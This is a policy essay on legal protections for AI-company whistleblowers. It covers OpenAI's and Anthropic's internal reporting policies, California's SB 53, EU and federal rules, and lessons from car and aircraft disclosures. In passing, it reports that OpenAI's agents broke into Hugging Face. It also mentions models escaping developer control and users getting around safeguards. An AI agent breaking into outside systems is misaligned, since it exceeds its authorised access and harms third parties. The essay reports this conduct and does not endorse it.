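As of December 2026, employees of the largest US AI developers can report a safety problem anonymously inside the company, and those in California can also report it to the state's attorney general. The law usually protects them only if the problem is illegal or potentially catastrophic, and an AI system can be dangerous without clearly being either. In California, where most of these companies have their headquarters, contractors have less protection than employees. A federal bill that would cover both groups has not passed.

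### OpenAI's policy

In October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier AI developer to publish its whistle-blowing policy. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) let staff report concerns to their manager, HR, the legal department or an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. AIWI, which supports AI whistle-blowers, reviewed the policy with outside experts, and its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists seven problems likely to deter well-informed insiders. One was the large role of company lawyers, whose duty is to protect the company. OpenAI also did not commit to telling people what had happened to their reports, and it was unclear what would trigger an independent investigation.

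OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, is 13 pages long instead of three. It separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", which include any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. An employee can object to weak safeguards or gaps in the launch process without alleging that anybody broke a rule, and can take the matter to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line. OpenAI says it has no access to data that would identify an anonymous caller.

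OpenAI's policy applies to contractors and interns as well as employees. The company asks contractors to report a concern to their own employer first unless it involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. The policy mentions former staff only in an appendix for the European Union.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, gathers documents, interviews the people involved and normally gives an update within 30 days. It may also notify the board's Audit Committee. The section on safety concerns contains no deadlines. Compliance staff and subject experts consider whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They can pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that it is a business decision the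 right people are already handling. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

This makes some sense, because many safety concerns are disagreements about judgement that a compliance officer can't settle. But a review of who made a decision and what they knew can miss a bad decision. Thiokol's executives had the authority to approve the Challenger launch and had listened to their engineers for hours, so they might well have passed such a review.

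By AIWI's count, the new policy at least partly addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so AIWI may not have caused the changes. The policy still has no appeal process and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders, and an employee who disagrees with the outcome has no direct way to reach the Safety and Security Committee.

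OpenAI also lists leaks to the media among the kinds of misconduct that staff should report. An employee who gives a reporter confidential information therefore breaks OpenAI's own policy on raising concerns, except where EU law protects public disclosure.

### Anthropic and the companies that publish less

Anthropic has published a narrower policy that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and securing more capable models. AIWI notes that it is explicitly not a complete whistle-blowing policy, and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, the hotline company whose records Stubben and Welch studied. Anthropic wrote the policy for its employees and board members, but outside organisations that evaluate its models also seem able to use it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*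 describes two other channels for employees, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it had an unpublished policy that applied only to its own employees. The Chinese developer Zhipu declined to answer. In January 2026 AIWI reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published their policies.

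OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published how many reports they receive, how many prove correct, or what they change as a result. Without this information, employees have to guess from what happened to colleagues whether a report would do any good.

### What a company's promise is worth

Most US employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. AIWI explains that an internal policy creates a right employees can enforce in court only if it states so explicitly and their contracts do not disclaim it. OpenAI prohibits retaliation, but AIWI found no language that makes this promise legally binding beyond what statutes already require. OpenAI could discipline a manager who punished an employee for making a report, but the employee might have no grounds to sue.

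AIWI also cites research finding that internal whistle-blowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistle-blower laws. Most people report internally first, so internal whistle-blowers would make up most of these cases even if internal and external reporting were equally risky.

Still, a few laws protect only people who go outside the company. The Supreme Court ruled in Digital Realty that the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial regulation law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. AIWI advises insiders with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer before they use any channel.

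### What each law covers

The table compares the main laws, along with the federal bill.

| | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | A government agency, a superior or a colleague who can investigate | Damages, a $10,000 civil penalty and legal fees |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The attorney general, federal authorities, a superior or a colleague with similar duties who can investigate | A lawsuit, with legal fees if it succeeds |
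| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, former staff, job applicants, contractors and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Set by each country's law |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A superior, a colleague who can act, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay and compensation |

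### California

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, calls section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies. The section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, which matters for safety testers. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.6* sets out the same employee-friendly burden of proof that car and aircraft workers have under federal law. The remedies in the table come from *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide for employers by the law firm Seyfarth.

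Section 1102.5 protects only reports of suspected lawbreaking. LawAI gives the example of a company whose tests show that users can easily get around a model's safeguards and obtain very effective help with making biological weapons. If the company released the model anyway without breaking any law, section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who told the government.

The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that September, partly to close this gap. Under SB 53, an employee can report a danger that breaks no law if it comes from a "catastrophic risk". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also have certain causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack that an AI system carries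 out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

According to the definition reproduced by FindLaw, the protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A product engineer who discovered a dangerous capability by accident might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The earlier draft that LawAI analysed would also have protected contractors, but it required greater harm, with more than 100 people killed or seriously injured.

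But SB 53 indirectly helps employees outside that definition. It applies to companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 calculations, and requires those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) points out that a company that breaks its framework now breaks state law and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Any employee in California can therefore report the breach under section 1102.5, whatever her job. The same applies if the company makes false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

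This may help more employees than SB 53's own whistle-blower clause, but its value depends on how much the company promised. A vague framework is hard to violate, so a company that wants to avoid liability has a reason to promise less.

SB 53 also requires the larger developers to give risk staff an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. AIWI notes that the law requires quarterly reports on this activity to officers and directors, and that OpenAI's policy mentions neither the updates nor the reports. OpenAI may well provide both anyway. It lets all its staff use the anonymous channel, which the law doesn't require.

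SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts that stop their risk staff from making protected reports. An exit agreement like the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign could no longer lawfully keep such an employee from reporting to the attorney general, though it might still restrict what she told a newspaper.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, with two main differences. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and their safety frameworks must be more detailed. A more detailed framework gives employees more specific commitments to compare with what the company does. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law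 firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

The general whistle-blower laws in these states may matter more to employees than the new AI laws. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most states protect only reports of lawbreaking, but New York is an exception. Illinois seems to be another. LawAI explains that Illinois law protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Neither state requires the danger to threaten 50 people, so a safety tester in Chicago may have broader protection than one in San Francisco.

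### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells powerful models in Europe, wherever it is based. According to Kodama and Chen, the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the act from August 2026, if EU law governs their contracts. These people can use an online tool to report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

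The directive covers far more people than California's laws do, as OpenAI's EU appendix shows. It also protects some disclosures to the press. A worker may go public if she reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, if she reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if she reasonably fears that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

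Companies can also sign the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta declined. The signatories promised not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information they learned on the job about systemic risks, including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Workers need reasonable grounds to think the information is true, but it doesn't have to reveal a breach of law. The promise's wording could even cover a worker in California who wrote to the AI Office. But the companies made the promise to a regulator, so a worker probably couldn't sue over it.

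### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first.

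Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, Sayidali and colleagues reported. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistle-blower protections. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, according to The Washington Sun (December 2026).

Supporters of the Grassley bill have found several gaps in it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) strongly recommend removing the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". That wording would require a worker to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could claim that almost any response was appropriate. Gitau and colleagues would make reporting the danger enough to earn protection, as the law for federal employees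 has done for decades.

The bill also leaves out breaches of state law, although the states have passed most of the AI safety rules a US company could break. Its double back pay might not cover equity, which can be worth more to an AI researcher than her salary. It does not protect disclosures to the public. Bullock and Arnold (2025) add in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it probably would not cover fears about highly speculative future harms. The bill might therefore not have covered Jacob Coxon's warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, even if he had made it to Congress instead of on X.

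LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help someone else reproduce it. These are good reasons to send sensitive evidence to the government in confidence, but they do not justify protecting only reports of illegal or catastrophic risks.

### A contractor reports an inadequate test

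Suppose a self-employed contractor in California tests models for a large AI developer. The company gives her team three days with the final version of a model, although testers needed several weeks to find the previous model's most dangerous abilities. She believes that hackers could use the new model for attacks causing about $50 million in damage. The company releases it anyway. In its published framework, the company promises "appropriate" testing but gives no number of days, so the company has not clearly broken any law.

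She could start with the company's internal channels. At OpenAI, she could report a safety concern to Compliance or through the Integrity Line. The reviewers might close the matter after finding that senior staff had known about the three-day test and chosen to accept it. If OpenAI then ended her contract, it would be breaking its own policy, but she might have no way to enforce that policy. Anthropic's published channel would suit her report only if the short test breached the Responsible Scaling Policy. Based on what xAI said in 2025, its policy would not cover her.

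The contractor can write to California's attorney general, but the company could drop her for it. Section 1102.5 protects employees, so she would first have to persuade a court that she was one. She would also need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken a law, which is hard to show when the framework promises only "appropriate" testing. If it had promised ten days of testing, an employee on her team could have reported the three-day test as a violation, but the contractor would still have had to prove that she was an employee.

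SB 53's own protection excludes her for the same reason, and her damage estimate is also only a twentieth of the $1 billion threshold. Even if she thought the attacks could cost $2 billion and that the model could carry them out by itself, she could not safely report the danger to the attorney general, although a colleague on the risk staff who had seen the same test could.

The test results she would use as evidence may also be trade secrets. Section 1102.5 does not override genuine trade-secret protection, according to the law firm Work Lawyers. Federal law gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but LawAI notes that they must do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A contractor who suspects only that the model is dangerous may not qualify. She could describe her concern to the attorney general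 without attaching the results, but her report would then be much harder to corroborate.

She would be better off with a contract under EU law. The directive covers contractors, and Kodama and Chen note that the Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before its release. The code is not law, but a three-day test would give her a reasonable argument that the company had breached the AI Act. OpenAI's EU appendix protects good-faith reports even when it is uncertain whether the company broke the law. She could send her evidence to the AI Office, and might be able to go to a newspaper if nobody acted on it in time.

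The federal bill would help her in California too, since it covers independent contractors and does not require a breach of law. She would still have to show that $50 million of cyberattacks was a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety or national security, and the company would argue that three days of testing was an appropriate response. Her position would be worse if she worked for an outside evaluation group that tested the model under an unpaid partnership. Gitau and colleagues point out that such a tester is not the developer's employee or contractor, so the bill would not stop the developer from retaliating against her.

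Neither the US laws in the table nor the federal bill would protect her if she took the results to a journalist or an independent evaluator such as METR. Yet AI companies increasingly present outside evaluators as a safeguard. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) describes a September accord, signed by OpenAI's president, in which companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch, who leads AIWI, notes that President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". The accord may give evaluators more access to the models, but a contractor who told an evaluator about the three-day test without the company's permission would depend on the company's goodwill.

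## Which lessons from cars and aircraft apply to AI developers?

Engineers at AI companies are about as well placed to notice a hidden hazard as engineers at Ford or Boeing were, and their employers have similar reasons to keep quiet about it. The comparison is weaker once somebody reports the hazard. A regulator who hears about a badly fitted fuel line can inspect it and order a recall, but there is no agreed test for a dangerous AI model, and few officials could run one. Stronger legal protection for whistleblowers alone could therefore produce more warnings than anyone in government can judge.

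Lawmakers already rely on the comparison. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Grassley's bill follows the procedure of earlier whistleblower laws, including the one for car workers. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the bill as part of a long series of protections that Congress has written one industry at a time.

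### The argument by analogy

The case for borrowing from cars and aircraft goes roughly like this:

1. Insiders learn about hazards before outsiders do.
2. Firms have reasons to conceal those hazards.
3. Outsiders who learn about a hazard can act on it.
4. Disclosure therefore reduces harm.

Insiders clearly have the advantage with unreleased models, which hardly anyone else can use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how California should carry out its AI law, notes that AI companies hold much of the expertise needed to manage the risks. The advantage shrinks once a model is public, because anyone with an account can try to get a dangerous answer out of it, whereas Pinto owners could not crash-test their cars. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that thousands of outsiders are willing to test AI models, far more than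 the companies employ or hire to do it.

AI companies also have reasons to conceal hazards, since they compete over launch dates much as Boeing competed with Airbus. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 developers on openness. On average, developers scored 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures to reduce them. Customers therefore know little, but the scores don't show that anyone hid a known danger. OpenAI itself revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

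The weakest premise in applying these lessons to AI developers is that outsiders can act on what workers disclose. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch argue that California's law does not require a developer to address a risk, even one likely to cause harm, until the harm has occurred. They also cite a survey by Koch's group, AIWI, in which no respondent from a frontier developer was confident that the government would understand and act on a concern. The article gives no sample size, and worried people may have been more likely to respond.

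A successful disclosure at an AI company may reduce harm less than one at a carmaker. When Ford protected the Pinto's tank, its rivals had no reason to weaken theirs. If one AI company delays a model, a less careful competitor may win its customers. This is a serious problem for people who want the whole industry to slow down, but much less of one for a worker who wants her employer to close a gap in a safeguard.

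### What makes AI hazards harder to report

GM's specification set a minimum torque for its ignition switch, so an engineer could measure the switch and show that it was bad. AI has few such numbers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, contrasts AI with nuclear power, where facilities fall into hazard categories that each require certain safeguards. AI developers mostly write their own rules. If a government set a limit, it might also struggle to measure whether a model exceeded it, because there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation yet, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge.

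Some warnings are forecasts rather than reports of an existing fault. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that experts disagree widely about the risks of powerful AI, which may make it hard to prove a "substantial and specific danger", a phrase the federal bill also uses. An employee with only a forecast is in much the same position as the Thiokol engineers, whose managers wanted proof that the joint would fail. But many AI reports would describe events that an investigator can check, such as a model helping a tester plan an attack or a company skipping a test it had promised.

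Car and spacecraft engineers were often listened to only after an accident. Sayidali and colleagues note that US financial whistle-blower laws also followed the collapse of Enron and the 2008 crisis, and they urge Congress to act before an equivalent AI disaster. The first unmistakable AI accident could be far worse than a car fire. Ziosi describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The dilemma would ease if smaller failures came first, and the Hugging Face break-in suggests that some will.

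AI companies also release products much faster. David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches in three and a half years. At that pace, OpenAI would launch two or three models in the ten months GM took to recall the Cobalt after Mark Hood took its switch apart. But an AI company can also withdraw an online model in a day, without waiting for a million owners to visit a dealer, though it can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

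Pay gives AI developers unusual power over their staff. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, 44% to 57% of it in equity. Sayidali and colleagues explain that employees often can't sell that equity until the company arranges a sale.

An engineer on this pay who loses her job for reporting a hazard and goes three years without work would lose about $1.67 million. The federal bill's double back pay would give her $3.3 million if back pay included equity, and between $1.4 million and $1.9 million if it did not. Even the smaller award would roughly cover her lost pay. The bigger threat is to equity she has already earned, like the stake Daniel Kokotajlo risked, and it is unclear whether the bill would protect that.

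Foreign employees may have more to lose. Ganz and Koch point out that many depend on their employer for a visa, so a dismissal could force them to leave the country before a court hears their claim.

The AI industry is also small, and Beri and Baker think its close social ties could make whistle-blowing more damaging for the whistle-blower. One AI employee, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, expected using official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A missed promotion or a cancelled invitation would be much harder to prove in court as retaliation than a dismissal.

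### What makes them easier to report

A dismissed AI researcher probably has better job prospects than a dismissed aircraft inspector. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. They use it to show how much a whistle-blower might give up, but it also shows how badly rival companies want AI researchers. That demand will help a dismissed researcher only if those companies don't see her as a liability.

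Evidence about AI can also be easier to check. Tests of a model usually leave logs, and an investigator with access can rerun the same test on an identical copy, whereas Hood had to search salvage yards for old switches. Bommasani and colleagues add that a method for getting around one model's safeguards often works on others, so an official might be able to check part of a claim about a secret model by testing a public one. But the same digital records can also reveal who the source was.

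Outside evaluators may see a model before its release and have less to gain from launching it. The car industry had no close equivalent in the 1970s. But these evaluators work under the developer's terms. According to Bommasani and colleagues, companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, so researchers risk bans or lawsuits. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a "safe harbor" like the one that protects people who look for software security flaws.

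### Designs for better reporting

**Protection for reports of serious danger.** Several Boeing employees asked whether MCAS was dangerous without alleging that it broke a rule, and aviation law might not have protected them. To close this gap, Ganz and Koch recommend protecting reports of danger to public safety, health or national security, however the danger arises. The employee's belief would have to be one that someone with similar expertise could reasonably hold. Ganz and Koch would also protect reports that are part of an employee's job, so that a company could not dismiss a safety tester's warning as routine work.

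*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes a broader proposal that would protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That might cover Jacob Coxon's warning about the AI race, but could also cover almost any criticism of an AI company. The guide's standard seems the better compromise because it still requires a danger that an investigator could look for.

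A new law should also address confidentiality agreements that deter employees from reporting without ever being tested in court. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the US Government Accountability Office that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know that. An SEC rule prohibits companies from imposing such agreements, whether or not they enforce them, and one company paid $18 million for breaking it. The current AI bills would only stop a company from enforcing an agreement after someone had spoken.

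**Reports need a technically able recipient.** NHTSA had reports linking GM's ignition switch to its airbags but did not see their importance. An office receiving reports about AI could easily make the same kind of mistake. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue that handling reports properly may matter even more than protecting the people who make them, and the history of car and aircraft disclosures supports this view.

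Ganz and Koch want the agency to have AI experts available, and California's attorney general has announced plans to hire one. Ganz and Koch also want the agency to acknowledge a report within a set time and then give a substantive reply, and they point to the EU's limits of seven days and three months. Three months is nearly as long as the average gap between the OpenAI launches that Robinson worked on, so an urgent warning would need a faster route. The agency would also need enough staff. Beri and Baker report that the SEC received about 25,000 tips in 2024, and that critics estimate 30 to 50 people sort its tips. Each would have had at least 500 to read.

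In 2016 a Boeing employee raised concerns about MCAS, but the company's test pilots played them down and the FAA never heard about them. An independent expert might have encouraged the employee to persist. Beri and Baker recommend a confidential advice service within the whistle-blower office, partly because stress can impair people's judgement. They cite a study of 26 whistle-blowers in the drug industry, half of whom reported stress-related health problems.

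AIWI already offers Third Opinion, which lets AI insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. Psst.org, one of the groups behind the report by Wilson and colleagues, accepts fragments of information and helps people decide what to do with them. An adviser who hears from several employees might notice that they are describing the same hazard, a connection nobody made for the Boeing workers.

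**Anonymous two-way reporting.** Boeing's staff doubted that its reporting system kept them anonymous, and some never learned what had happened to their reports. Beri and Baker suggest accepting anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. If the platform carried messages both ways, investigators could ask the informant questions and share what they had found. Anonymity will often be fragile, though. If only four people ran a test, the company could infer that a report describing it probably came from one of them.

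**Direct access to the board.** Thiokol's objections to the Challenger launch never reached the NASA officials with the final say. Ganz and Koch propose that the board run the internal channel, independently of executives and company lawyers, and ideally that employees be able to report to it directly. Employees could then bypass a manager who played down bad news. But directors also care about the company's revenue, and Leopold Aschenbrenner says he received a formal warning after sending board members a memo. Board access is therefore useful alongside an external channel but shouldn't replace it.

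**Protected contact with outside evaluators.** Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. A written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would have let both sides check his conduct against it. Evaluators need protection too. Gitau and colleagues would extend the federal bill to anyone who receives access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. As a warning, they cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistle-blower cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress later had to widen the law.

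Legal protection would not make evaluators fully independent. They rely on developers for access, as Boeing's authorised representatives relied on the company for their pay. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants.

Courtland Kelley got nothing from his lawsuit, whereas Kim Gwang-ho received a large award. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI informants at least the 10% to 30% of penalties that the SEC pays. But SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so at those rates the maximum fine for one violation would bring an award of $100,000 to $300,000, which is less than the median Anthropic engineer earns in seven months.

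Larger awards would need larger penalties. Gitau and colleagues propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation. If lawmakers applied the same scale to safety violations, a company with $5 billion in revenue could pay $50 million, and an informant could receive $5 million to $15 million. Beri and Baker point out that the award would have to stay below the penalty. Otherwise the company and the informant could arrange a violation and split the profit. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule would still receive no award.

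### Objections to wider protection

AI companies spend heavily on research that a rival could copy, so they have good reason to fear leaks. Wilson and colleagues argue that an employee can often report that a model is dangerous without revealing how the company trained it. If she needs trade secrets as evidence, she can give them to the government alone. One precedent is a federal rule on hazardous chemicals that requires employers to make trade secrets available for accident investigations and safety audits. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from California's public records law (LegiScan, *Bill Text*).

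Wilson and colleagues also say there are few examples of whistle-blowers damaging a company by exposing its secrets. This evidence is weaker because companies may prefer to settle such cases quietly. The government must also be able to keep the secrets safe, which Bommasani and colleagues make a condition of their own proposals. Overall, the replies justify confidential reports to officials much better than they justify disclosures to the press, for which they are weak.

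Disclosing dangerous technical details is a harder problem. Knowing where the Pinto's fuel tank was did not help anyone set the car on fire, but a newspaper that explained how to make a model design a weapon could cause the harm it was warning about. The same method may work on several companies' models, so fixing one would not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues would describe a risk publicly in general terms and give the specifics first to the people who can fix it. Cybersecurity researchers already work this way, but the person reporting has to be patient and may believe that the company is stalling.

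Wider protection would also bring more mistaken alarms. Suppose an AI office receives 200 reports a year, of which 10 describe a real and serious danger. If its reviewers recognise nine of those ten but also believe one in ten of the other 190, they will pursue 9 real dangers and 19 false alarms. If better training cut the share of mistaken reports they believe to one in fifty, they would pursue only about 4 false alarms.

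Beri and Baker make a similar point about penalties. They argue that the number of false reports matters little as long as few succeed. If many succeed, companies expect to be fined even when they obey the law, so they have less reason to obey it. Checking reports confidentially would further limit the damage from false ones. Audi lost most of its American sales after a television programme, and a private inquiry by engineers would have cost it far less. But expert review helps only with claims that can be tested, and no reviewer can currently tell whether a forecast that AI will kill everyone is a false alarm.

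Some people will present a personal grievance as a safety concern. At least a third of the whistle-blowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have been motivated partly by a grudge, and at least 87% had a moral motive, so at least a fifth must have had both. A grudge evidently does not make a report false, but the sample includes only successful reports, so we can't tell from it how often grudges lead to false ones. Ganz and Koch would protect reports regardless of motive, which seems right because investigators can check evidence more easily than motives.

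Their proposal to presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report is riskier, because a poor performer could file a report to delay her dismissal. But without such a presumption, retaliation can be very hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. A presumption would make the company produce its evidence, and an employer with a good reason for the dismissal could still win.

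The last worry is that people inside AI companies will become less candid if any colleague might report them. Chan reported that OpenAI defended its dismissal of Korbak and two other safety researchers by saying that its work required "a high degree of trust". Managers who fear disclosure may stop writing down their doubts, as Viscusi believes carmakers did after the Pinto case. The three researchers feared instead that OpenAI's handling of their dismissals would discourage staff from disagreeing openly. Both fears are plausible, and there is little direct evidence on which effect is larger at AI companies.

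Legislators could reduce the first risk by requiring companies to record their safety tests and report the results, so that managers could not avoid disclosure by putting nothing in writing. Ganz and Koch want California to use its powers under SB 53 to set detailed reporting requirements, partly because they think public safety should not depend on employees risking their careers.
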